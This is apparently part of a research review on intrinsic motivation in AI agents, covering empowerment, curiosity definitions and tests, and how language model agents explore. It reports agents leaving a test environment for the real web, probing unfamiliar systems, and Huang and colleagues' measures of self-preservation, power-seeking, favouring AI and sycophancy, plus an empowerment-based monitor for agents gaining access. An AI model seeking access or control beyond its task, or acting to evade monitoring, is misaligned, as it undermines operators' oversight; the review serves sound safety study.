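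Empowerment depends on the environment, the agent's position in it, and the agent's sensors and available actions. It does not depend on the agent's policy, because it is a maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

An agent's empowerment depends on what it can perceive as well as what it can change. *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the subject (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), describes a grid with a box in the middle. An agent that can push and perceive the box has more empowerment near it than elsewhere. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, the box makes no difference to its empowerment. By this definition, a new monitoring tool can raise an agent's empowerment even if it doesn't let the agent change anything new.

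### Counting cells on a grid

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach:

E = log₂(number of reachable states)

Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. It has 5 × 5 = 25 possible two-step sequences, but many end in the same cell. Going north and then south, for example, has the same result as staying put twice. In the open, the agent can reach its own cell, the 4 cells one step away and the 8 cells two steps away, for a total of 13 cells. In a corner, it can reach only 6.

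| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues used the same five actions in a maze of 100 cells. Salge and colleagues report that empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits there, or from about 11 reachable cells to about 46. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. The calculation covers only five steps, so this relationship depends on the maze being much the same throughout.

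A longer horizon doesn't always help. If the agent has enough steps to reach all 100 cells from anywhere, its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits in every cell, so the measure no longer distinguishes between positions.

### Surprise without control

The difference between empowerment and curiosity is easier to see when the mutual information is written as a subtraction:

I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

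*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) explains that H(S′) is high when the agent's actions lead to many different states, and H(S′|A) is low when each action's result is predictable. Empowerment is high when both conditions hold.

Suppose the walls of a room show one of 16 patterns, drawn at random at each step regardless of what the agent does. The next pattern has an entropy of 4 bits. Knowing the agent's action doesn't reduce this, so H(S′|A) is also 4 bits and the agent's empowerment over the patterns is 4 − 4 = 0 bits. If the agent has a dial that sets the pattern, H(S′|A) falls to zero and its empowerment is 4 bits. The table compares these rooms once the agent has learned how they work, and adds a two-colour lamp that turns the agent's chosen colour nine times in ten.

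| Environment | Surprise per step | Information gain | Empowerment over one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room that never changes | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Room that changes at random | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Room with a 16-way dial | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Lamp that obeys 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

An agent rewarded for surprise would still be drawn to the random room, as it would to the fair coin, but an agent rewarded for information gain would not. An agent rewarded for empowerment would choose the dial and keep it even with nothing left to learn there, so running out of new things to find would not weaken its drive.

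Experiments with learned estimates support the claim that uncontrollable noise adds no empowerment. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) reports that an agent reached the same empowerment with and without moving distractors that it could see but not affect. In another test, the agent saw two pictures of digits and could raise or lower either digit, but the picture of that digit was chosen at random. There were 60,000² possible pairs of pictures but only 100 pairs of digits. The agent reached an empowerment equivalent to 99.5 states, so it had learned to ignore nearly all the variation it could not control.

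Empowerment has its own counterpart to the noisy television. Belikov points out that an agent may get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and gives immediate, predictable feedback. Belikov proposes giving the agent a limited supply of energy, so that it has to leave the switch to recharge, but does not test this remedy.

Researchers disagree about how closely control and learning are linked. Salge and colleagues call empowerment a complement to curiosity, because it ranks situations the agent already understands and gives no reason to investigate unfamiliar ones. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) similarly holds that seeking control may improve an agent's model of its environment as a side effect, but that the two aims are not equivalent in general. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues instead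 that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will necessarily increase its empowerment.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of empowerment is meant. *Active Inference* (2026) separates what the environment makes possible from what the agent believes to be possible. Learning how a dial works doesn't change the dial's capacity, but it lets the agent use the dial. Even so, "necessarily" seems too strong, because an agent that wrongly believes it controls the random room will lower its estimate of its own empowerment as its model improves.

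### Having control and seeking it

An agent can have high empowerment without having done anything to get it. If an operator gives a coding agent an administrator's password, the agent's empowerment rises, whatever its policy. An agent seeks empowerment if its policy tends to take it to states where empowerment is high. Training can produce such a policy by rewarding empowerment directly, and might also produce one by rewarding tasks that require access or tools.

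*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) defines *effective empowerment* as the mutual information under the agent's own policy, rather than the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. In the open grid, an agent that chooses among the 25 two-step sequences with equal probability has an effective empowerment of 3.54 bits, slightly below the capacity of 3.70 bits, because the agent ends up in some cells more often than others. An agent that always walks to the same cell has an effective empowerment of zero, since its choice never varies.

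An agent rewarded for being in states with high capacity would therefore walk from the corner into the open and could then stand still, without using any of its 3.70 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues note more generally that such an agent calculates how its actions could affect the world without having to carry them out.

Designers usually have to train on an estimate, and this changes the behaviour. One method that Belikov describes uses an inverse model, as Pathak and colleagues did, but rewards the agent when that model can tell which action it took:

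r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

q is the probability that the inverse model gives to the action the agent took, and π is the probability that the policy gave it beforehand. The reward is high when the action was hard to predict in advance but easy to recover from its effects. This rewards the agent for varying its actions and leaving clear traces of them. If the strength of actions is unlimited, the agent can also raise its reward by acting more forcefully, so Belikov recommends limiting their range.

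An agent can also be rewarded for increasing someone else's control. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to maximise the empowerment of the person it helps. An assistant can also reduce someone's control without gaining from it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of a bystander whose actions could lead to many different states until an assistant learned to help somebody else, after which they all led to the same state.

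### Estimating empowerment from text

On a grid, a program can list every action and every result. This isn't possible for a language model agent, because it can write almost any text, and the web page it receives in reply may never appear again in the same form. EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), an algorithm published in 2025, instead estimates effective empowerment from records of what agents did.

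The algorithm takes triples from the records, each containing an observation, the agent's action and a later observation from the same run. An existing text model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation can end up close together. Small neural networks then learn to score how well a later observation fits what came before. One score uses only the earlier observation, and another also uses the action. Training raises the scores when the later observation comes from the same triple and lowers them when it comes from a different one.

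The difference between the two scores approximates, up to a constant,

log [ p(s* | s, a) / p(s* | s) ]

where s is the earlier observation, a the action and s* the later observation. Suppose an agent on a login page has a 10 per cent chance of later seeing a list of customer orders, and an 80 per cent chance if it has just typed a certain password. Typing the password makes the list eight times as likely, which contributes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The average over many triples is the estimate of effective empowerment. At no point does the algorithm use the task or the reward.

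Records of ordinary behaviour are a weaker basis for measuring empowerment than the original definition requires. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent free to try any sequence of actions, which isolates what the actions cause. In a record, an action and a later page can be correlated because both follow from the same plan, even if the action had little effect.

EELMA's developers first tested it on two text games small enough to calculate the true empowerment by counting. In one, an agent crosses a grid and pushes boxes out of its way, and in the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between rods. The estimates were fairly close to the true values when the game described its state in a fixed format. When a language model reworded each description, the average estimate for the grid was still close, at 0.155 bits against a true value of 0.134. For the Tower of Hanoi it was 0.025 bits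 against 0.295, so it missed most of the empowerment. A language model did even worse when asked to estimate empowerment directly from the definition and a summary of the data. Its answers were 10 to 25 times too high.

In both games, agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing the instructions to reason step by step lowered estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting agents remember the previous three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and available moves were the same throughout, so these differences come from how the agents used their options.

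The developers then used WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out realistic errands. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all much weaker than current models. On three of the four sites, the correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

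These correlations are less impressive than they look. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily arise by chance with so few points, although the best of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, managed only 0.16. The reward also counted a success for less if it took more steps. The results for the imitation of Reddit, a discussion site, show how much this matters:

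| Model | Tasks completed | Average reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

The o3 agent completed the most tasks, more than three times as many as GPT-4o-mini, but the two had about the same estimated empowerment.

Qwen's empowerment on this site was also similar to theirs, although it did poorly at the tasks. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment for outside pages, most often the real Reddit. The developers think the model confused the copy with the original. The outside pages had nothing to do with the task, but they made the agent's results more varied, which raised the empowerment estimate.

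Something similar happened in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. For airline requests, larger Qwen models had more empowerment and more reward. For retail requests, where the models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of tasks, the smaller models had more empowerment. They invented many kinds of invalid tool call, each with its own error message. This raised their empowerment because mutual information requires only that actions predict what follows.

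### When an agent logs in

EELMA can also score a single action, which might let an overseer find the moments when an agent gains control. The developers tested this on WebArena's shop administration site by removing the automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in before it could do its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never did, and neither did GPT-4o in 20 runs without memory.

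Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. The difference was clear for passwords (0.154 against −0.112 bits) but not statistically significant for usernames, for which there were only 22 invalid entries. Usernames should also score lower than passwords, because a username gives no access until the password is entered. The algorithm identified logging in as an important step even though the benchmark gave no reward for it and nobody had labelled it.

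The developers suggest using such scores to screen for agents that gain administrator rights or enter restricted areas, since nobody would have to list the dangerous actions in advance. The result makes this plausible but is far from demonstrating it. Most of the agents' successful logins happened in the same way, on one site. The estimator also learns from recorded runs, so it may not respond to kinds of access that don't appear in them.

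The jump in empowerment also doesn't show why the agent logged in. The task required it, and the standard prompt for these agents gives the address of the page that holds the passwords. An agent following instructions and an agent collecting access for its own ends could type the same password and get the same score. EELMA's developers accept that an agent with high empowerment isn't necessarily power-seeking. To find out whether an agent wants control, researchers would have to see what it does when it can gain more control than the task requires.

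### Bits that do not matter

Mutual information does not measure how much outcomes matter. An agent that can write any string of 100 zeros and ones to a scratch file therefore has 100 bits of empowerment, given enough steps, while an agent whose only choice is whether to cut off a hospital's electricity has 1 bit.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case in which this leads an assistant badly astray. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can offer either of two interfaces:

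- A board has seven switches, and at each step the person can flip one or do nothing. This gives 8 choices at each of three steps, so 8³ = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. None of the switches affects any of the four goals.
- A helpful interface lets the person reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never. This gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. The person can attain whichever goal they have.

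An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment will offer the useless board, and adding switches or steps makes its preference stronger.

Empowerment and useful control can differ even outside contrived examples. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal and no control was wasted. They ranked the states by empowerment and by how well a person could attain the goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means complete agreement). Empowerment was a fair guide to useful control in these environments, but it doesn't replace checking which outcomes a person can control.

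## How curiosity in a language model agent can be defined and measured

A robot trained on a novelty bonus has an explicit curiosity mechanism, but a language model agent seldom does, so researchers have to define what counts as curiosity in one. Some look for mechanisms like those of the agents described so far, such as a component that predicts the environment and a preference for actions that improve its predictions. Others treat curiosity as a personality trait and give models the questionnaires and games that psychologists give to people, or count it among the motives that could lead an agent outside its authorised scope. Even an ordinary behaviour, such as asking a user what they meant, can count as curiosity under one definition and not under another.

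### Five conditions

Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity by its machinery. They consider the whole system, meaning the language model together with any memory, stored hypotheses and code that helps choose its actions, and set five conditions:

- *Predict the environment.* The system predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output don't count, because a model can be unsure what it will write next without being unsure about anything in the world.
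- *Update from interaction.* The predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes in it. Knowledge from earlier training doesn't count, and neither does text retrieved from a fixed library.
- *Act to learn.* The agent chooses actions partly because it expects their results to improve its predictions.
- *Retain the improvement.* The agent can still use what it learned once the observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once.
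- *Choose what to investigate.* The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting, instead of getting the question from a person or from the environment.

In their terms, a system that meets every condition except the last has task-driven curiosity, while one that also chooses what to investigate has open-ended curiosity.

Their example of two agents investigating a new material shows how the conditions work together. One agent explores at random and only adds its failed experiments to its context. The curious agent runs the experiment that best distinguishes between its hypotheses, revises them, and uses the revised hypotheses to choose its next experiment. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. Both predict that the material conducts electricity, but only one predicts that it dissolves in acid. Measuring the conductivity would give the agent 0 bits of information about which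 hypothesis is right, while testing the material in acid would give it 1 bit.

The curious agent in this example might still be exploring just to complete a task. An agent whose only aim is to find a use for the material would also choose the acid if the result could change what it does next. Amayuelas and colleagues require that a curious agent act in order to learn, which is meant to exclude agents that follow only task reward. But when information helps with the task, both kinds of agent make the same choice. A system can therefore appear to meet the conditions even if it has no drive to explore when exploring does not help with a task.

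Retention seems the hardest condition to justify as part of curiosity. A person with severe amnesia may forget by evening what they investigated that morning, but few people would deny that they were curious at the time. The condition also depends on storage, since an agent that writes its findings to a file can meet it, while one that makes the same discoveries within a single long context does not.

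### Which systems qualify

Amayuelas and colleagues apply the conditions to systems whose designs are public. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, saves working programs in a library that grows as it plays, and retrieves them for similar tasks. Amayuelas and colleagues count this as memory rather than curiosity, because no part of Voyager scores predictions about how the game will respond, so it cannot choose actions based on what it would learn from them.

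WorldLLM meets every condition except choosing what to investigate. People still specify the environment and the kinds of hypothesis it can consider. The system keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment works, and a language model revises them as results come in. It receives no task reward and chooses its actions using only intrinsic signals from the hypotheses. Prediction error worked best as the signal. Learning progress, the rate at which predictions improve, did worse because it was hard to estimate. WorldLLM never changes the language model's weights, so even by this strict standard, fixed weights don't rule out curiosity.

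AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions. A language model gives its degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after running an experiment on real data. The size of the change serves as the reward for a search through a tree of further hypotheses. People supply the datasets but no research goal.

By the same standard, AlphaEvolve doesn't choose what to investigate, because a person defines the score that it evolves programs to raise. Few human scientists would do well by this standard either, since most work on problems, instruments and data that other people gave them. The condition is probably best treated as a matter of degree.

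### Four tests of behaviour

An ordinary coding agent has no separate list of hypotheses to inspect. If it predicts the results of its commands, it does so somewhere inside the model. For such cases, Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test of each condition except choosing what to investigate:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Before acting, the agent predicts the result, and the experimenter scores the prediction against what happens. |
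| Update from interaction | The agent receives a controlled set of observations. Its errors on other, unseen responses should then fall by more than those of an agent that did not receive them. |
| Act to learn | The agent chooses between actions of similar value to its task. It should prefer the more informative one, and should stop preferring it when the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal. |
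| Retain the improvement | The experimenter clears the context but keeps the agent's stored memory. Its accuracy should survive this, but not the loss of the memory as well. |

The test of updating includes a comparison agent because language models already know so much before the test begins. An agent that correctly predicts an error message may have learned it from the system it is working with, or may have read thousands of similar messages in training. Common benchmarks for research agents don't help distinguish these cases, because they score the finished work and not the predictions made along the way.

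Asking an agent to predict a result before acting prompts it to think about results, so the test may create the behaviour it is meant to measure. Testing whether an agent acts to learn may also require a different method, because a trained language model may have no separate intrinsic signal to remove. The experimenter could tell the agent in advance what the informative action would reveal. An agent that chose the action for its information should then stop choosing it, whereas one that chose it out of habit should continue. To tell whether the agent sought the information for its task, the experimenter would also have to make the information useless for the task and require the agent to give something up to get it.

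### Learning within the context

The most serious objection to Amayuelas and colleagues is that language models already learn while they work. A model that has seen several examples of a pattern in its context predicts the next one better, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and some interpret it as approximate Bayesian updating. An agent that has run ten commands on an unfamiliar server might likewise predict the eleventh result better than the first.

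Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) directly measured how models update their estimates on new evidence in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug raises a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells. They then revealed the results of up to 16 other experiments one at a time and asked the model for a probability after each. Every model became more confident of the right answer as results came in. On average, the models raised their estimates after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones.

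However, the models generally changed their beliefs more than the evidence justified. When Qwen3, an open model, answered without reasoning first, its changes were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one roughly three times in four, but their probabilities were so badly calibrated that they scored no better overall than if they had always answered 50 per cent.

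Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the conditions of predicting and updating, but they argue that it doesn't, by itself, make an agent choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that its benefits last only as long as the context. The objection is reasonable, since a model can learn from whatever it happens to see without seeking anything out. But it applies only to in-context learning by itself, and an agent also has a policy, which training may have shaped to make use of what the model can learn.

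*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* describes an attempt to build such a policy on purpose. The researchers first trained a small network on many sample environments until it could predict results from the preceding history, and then froze it. They trained a second network to choose actions and rewarded it for each observation according to how much that observation helped the frozen network predict all the later ones:

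r = Σ [ log p(later observation | full history) − log p(later observation | history without this observation) ]

One of their tests was *Mastermind*, in which a player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs and learns after each guess how many were right. In the ordinary game, agents trained on this reward, on a form of learning progress or on plain surprise all did about as well as agents trained for the task itself. The researchers then had the game replace any guessed peg of one particular colour with a random colour before giving feedback. Agents trained on surprise now did worse than random guessing, while the others still did well. The same thing happened in a game about discovering how potions transform stones.

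After training, such an agent still makes informative guesses when it meets a new code, even though its weights are fixed. This is strong evidence against inferring that an agent explores randomly because it is a fixed function. Training between episodes can produce a policy that acts to learn within an episode, even though, as Amayuelas and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights between episodes and not in response to what the agent has just seen.

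The paper also contains a proof that limits the method. On average, the reward equals

information gain + carry-over − residual

The information gain is what an agent learns from the observation about how the environment works. The residual is what an agent would still learn about the environment from the observation if it had already seen everything that came after it. It shrinks as the episode gets longer, because the later observations leave less unknown. The carry-over is what an observation reveals about the next state even to an agent that already knows all the rules. Suppose a server goes up and down at random but tends to stay in the same state for a while. Checking it helps an agent predict the next check, so the agent earns reward for checking even if it knows the failure rate exactly and has nothing left to learn about how the server works. The researchers prove that no reward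 computed from finitely many of the frozen network's predictions can match information gain exactly in every environment of this kind.

In *Mastermind* there is no carry-over because one guess doesn't affect the feedback on the next. The carry-over also disappears when the environment has no randomness, so Amayuelas and colleagues make a slightly too strong claim when they take the result to mean that the method works only when actions don't change the environment. Much of what a coding agent does, such as editing a file and rerunning a test, involves almost no randomness. A somewhat biased reward may also produce useful exploration, but nobody has shown this yet because all three sets of experiments used independent trials.

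The experiments used small, purpose-built networks, so they don't show that commercial language model agents act in order to learn. Large models are often poorly calibrated, and they gain less from each new observation as the context grows. But the experiments don't rule out curiosity in these opaque systems, and Amayuelas and colleagues treat it as undemonstrated rather than absent. Their main claim, that current agents "explore stochastically", is too strong to fit that position.

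### Is the exploration random?

Psychologists distinguish *random exploration*, in which a person's choices vary by chance, from *directed exploration*, in which the person favours options they know less about. Suppose someone has played one slot machine twenty times and another only once, and both have paid the same on average. They would favour the machine they have played once if their exploration were directed, but would have no preference if it were random.

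*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured random and directed exploration by fitting statistical models to the choices of people and language models playing the same two games. One game had two options with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. The other had four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. Language models that reasoned before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, used both kinds of exploration, and in the short game they used about as much of each as people did. In the drifting game, their directed exploration was much less effective than that of people, who kept better track of options they had neglected.

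These games reward players for every choice, so a player has to give up some reward to explore. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) removes this conflict. Its game has four buttons, one of which shows red 90 per cent of the time, while the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with no reward for what comes up, and then has to name the odd one out. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round.

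The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be the biased one. Each button starts with a 25 per cent chance of being biased. If the player presses A and sees red, the probability for A rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5 per cent, so the player should press A again. If A shows green, its probability falls to about 6 per cent, and the player should try another button. A player who follows this strategy and then names the most likely button wins 67.8 per cent of games. People won about 61 per cent, and so did the best language models.

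When GPT-5 did little reasoning, the buttons it pressed were, on average, barely more likely than chance to be the biased one. With extended reasoning, that average probability rose to 61 per cent by the end of the longest games. So the same model can explore nearly at random or follow the evidence, depending on how much it reasons.

Reasoning helped models interpret evidence more than it helped them gather it. Across eight models, it reduced losses from bad final choices by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from bad button presses by only 3. Several models interpreted evidence at least as well as people. They all gathered it worse than people did, though for one model the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

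Igoe and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models and more realistic material. They showed a model a biological hypothesis and 16 experiments with hidden results, and told it to choose which result to see. A random first choice yielded an average of 0.023 bits of information about the hypothesis, and the best result from a prompted model was 0.062 bits. The researchers also trained a model to provide probabilities, and used a program to calculate each experiment's expected information gain from them. The first choice made this way yielded 0.155 bits.

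The comparison somewhat favours the program, because a model from the same trained family also scored the results. The program was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 in how fast belief in the right answer grew. When the researchers directly asked one of their trained models to pick an experiment, it chose no better than the commercial models, although its probabilities were much better calibrated. Its good predictions improved the choice only when a separate calculation used them. This supports Amayuelas and colleagues in treating acting to learn as a separate condition.

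"Stochastically" is therefore too strong a description of current models, at least when they reason first. Their choices respond to what they don't know, but they gather information less efficiently than they could, and often less efficiently than people do. However, all three experiments measured an ability. Each gave the models a goal and a reason to gather information, so good performance is evidence of instrumental exploration, and an agent could do very well at all of these tasks without ever looking at anything it didn't need to.

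### Whether the mechanism matters for safety

For some safety purposes, a behavioral category would be more useful than the one Amayuelas and colleagues define, which they call "computational, not behavioral". If an agent runs an unfamiliar command and wipes a disk, the data is lost whether the agent predicted the outcome, hoped to learn from it or picked the command by chance. Removing the agent's permission to run the command would have prevented the loss in each case. And an agent that meets all five conditions may be harmless if it can only investigate a text game.

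The mechanism matters more when someone has to predict what an agent will do in an untested situation. If an agent tries odd commands by chance, a developer can run it a thousand times and estimate how often it does so. Such an estimate is less reliable for an agent that acts to learn, because it will concentrate on whatever it understands least. It might behave perfectly on a test machine it knows well and start probing when it meets a new one. Retention also matters here, though it is doubtful whether it is part of curiosity. An agent that remembers what it found can map a company's network over many sessions instead of starting again each time.

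A safety evaluator can use the four behavioural tests without deciding whether to call the agent curious. Their authors acknowledge that passing the tests shows that a system behaves as the conditions require, but not how it produces that behaviour. The test of acting to learn is probably the most useful to an evaluator, because it is relevant to what an agent will do next.

### Questionnaires and games

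Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did Apple Fall*, tested language models for curiosity as psychologists test people. Their framework, CuriosityEval, starts with a standard questionnaire of 24 statements, such as "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn." The model rates how well each describes it, from 1 to 7. The statements fall into six groups:

- *Joyous exploration* is pleasure in new experiences and knowledge.
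- *Deprivation sensitivity* is frustration at an unsolved problem.
- *Stress tolerance* is the ability to cope with the anxiety that new situations cause.
- *Thrill seeking* is willingness to take risks for new experiences.
- *Overt social curiosity* is openly asking about other people.
- *Covert social curiosity* is interest in other people's lives without approaching them.

Wang and colleagues repeated the questionnaire 100 times with each of nine models and compared the averages with published results for people. These are the scores of four of the models:

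| | Joyous exploration | Deprivation sensitivity | Stress tolerance | Thrill seeking | Overt social | Covert social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 6.20 | 4.40 | 4.71 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.00 | 5.94 | 3.92 | 4.38 | 6.01 | 5.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.08 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.58 | 4.88 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.03 | 4.93 | 3.88 | 4.32 | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| People | 5.03 | 4.54 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 4.86 | 4.16 |

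All nine models, which are now old, rated themselves at least as high as people did on joyous exploration and higher on deprivation sensitivity. They all rated themselves lower than people did on stress tolerance and thrill seeking.

A model can describe itself as curious without acting that way, so Wang and colleagues added three games to the questionnaire. In the first, the model fills in the missing letters of a nine-letter word and can then ask to see the answer. In the second, it imagines itself in a submarine and chooses between two windows. One may show a known kind of fish, and the other may show an unknown kind. In the third, it chats with a simulated stranger for ten rounds while the researchers count its personal questions. The models generally behaved as their questionnaire answers would suggest. They sought answers and asked the stranger questions, but most were less willing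 than people to open the uncertain window.

The word game would be better evidence if it were clear whether looking at the answer reduces the model's reward. According to the main text, looking has no effect on any reward, but according to the prompt in the appendix, the model will lose part of its bonus. A request for the answer shows very little unless there is a penalty for looking. If there is one, the request suggests that the model will give something up for information it can no longer use, as one would expect of a drive. Even then, it isn't clear that a bonus mentioned in a prompt matters to a language model.

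The submarine game has a different problem. The fish in the uncertain window is picked at random, much like a fair coin toss, so an agent seeking information gain would have little reason to prefer that window. A low score may show that a model avoids risk, as Wang and colleagues think, or only that it is indifferent to noise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have no intrinsic trait of curiosity, partly because the models answered inconsistently. They measured consistency with McDonald's omega, which is close to 1 when answers to related statements rise and fall together. For people it was between 0.80 and 0.90 on every group of statements, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash it ranged from 0.29 to 0.61.

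The omega figures for people and models aren't comparable, however. In people, omega is high because some individuals are more curious than others, and the curious ones tend to agree with all the related statements. A model's omega comes from 100 runs of the same model. If the model had a perfectly stable level of curiosity, its runs would differ only by chance, and those differences needn't be correlated across statements, so a low omega is compatible with a stable trait. A high omega can be just as misleading. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave itself the top mark for joyous exploration in every run and received an omega of 1.000, although omega measures how answers vary together and these answers didn't vary.

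Their other main reason is stronger. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it was a curious student, or had it play a human with no emotions, its scores changed considerably. This is good evidence that the model's self-description isn't fixed. But developers and users normally run an agent with a particular prompt, and a tendency that depends on the prompt can still be quite regular under that prompt. For safety, what matters is how the agent behaves under the prompts people actually use.

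Wang and colleagues also showed that training can easily produce the outward signs of curiosity. They rewrote worked solutions to include more self-questioning, with phrases such as "What if" and "Why", and trained small models on them. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of detective puzzles rose from 40.3 to 64.0 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent after training on plain solutions. The model also wrote longer answers, which may explain part of the gain. The training used no intrinsic reward, so an inquisitive style is poor evidence that a model has one.

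### Curiosity as a motive for losing control

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. By this definition, an agent that searches forbidden folders at random is curious, but one that designs good experiments because its operators asked for them is not. The opposite is true under Amayuelas and colleagues' definition.

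Huang and colleagues measure curiosity with two tasks and average the scores. In the first, the model receives 200 ambiguous requests, and its score is the share for which it asks a clarifying question. In the second, the model answers 150 multiple-choice questions in which it can explore something unknown by giving up some safety, and its score is the share in which it chooses to explore.

The multiple-choice task fits the definition reasonably well, but the clarification task hardly fits it. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old backups, and three folders match that description. The agent could ask which one, open all three to find out, or guess. Asking is cautious and keeps the user in control, but it counts as a sign of risk in the scoring, so an agent that guessed and deleted the wrong folder would score better than one that asked.

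Averaging the scores from the two tasks makes the measure worse because opposite behaviors can get the same score. A model that always asks for clarification and never explores at the expense of safety gets 0.5, as does a model that never asks and always takes the dangerous option.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for curiosity and four other motives: self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. Curiosity scores were generally lower than scores for the other motives, while many models scored around 0.5 or more for favouring AI and for sycophancy. The scores are only loosely comparable, because each motive is tested with different tasks and a 0.3 on one may not be as serious as a 0.3 on another.

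They also ran three of the Qwen models with reasoning switched off. The models' motive scores were 18 to 33 per cent higher with reasoning on. These figures average all five motives, and the largest increase was in favouring AI, so they don't show that reasoning makes a model more curious. Even if curiosity did rise, the clarification task couldn't show whether the model had become more adventurous or had noticed more ambiguities.

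The framework's best-known result is a correlation of 0.84 between a model's risk score and how often it did something dangerous in simulations without being detected. The risk score is the average of the five motives multiplied by measures of harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring. Curiosity is only one of the five motives averaged in the first factor, so the correlation could be just as high even if curiosity had no predictive value.

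The low scores here are consistent with the eagerness for information that Wang and colleagues found. Their word game required the model to give up little or nothing for an answer, while half of Huang and colleagues' measure involved a choice between exploration and safety. A model could well seek information when it has little to lose and refuse when seeking it is dangerous. But both studies measure curiosity through answers to questions or reactions to a described scene. Neither shows what a model does when it can explore an unfamiliar computer system.

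## How language model agents explore when they have a task

An agent with a task has to judge how much to find out before it commits to an approach. Researchers first tested language models on this with *bandit* problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it picked.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could find the button that paid out most often. In the harder version, one of five buttons paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. With a plain prompt and 500 presses, GPT-4 permanently stopped pressing the best button in more than 60 per cent of runs. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way and kept pressing every button about equally often.

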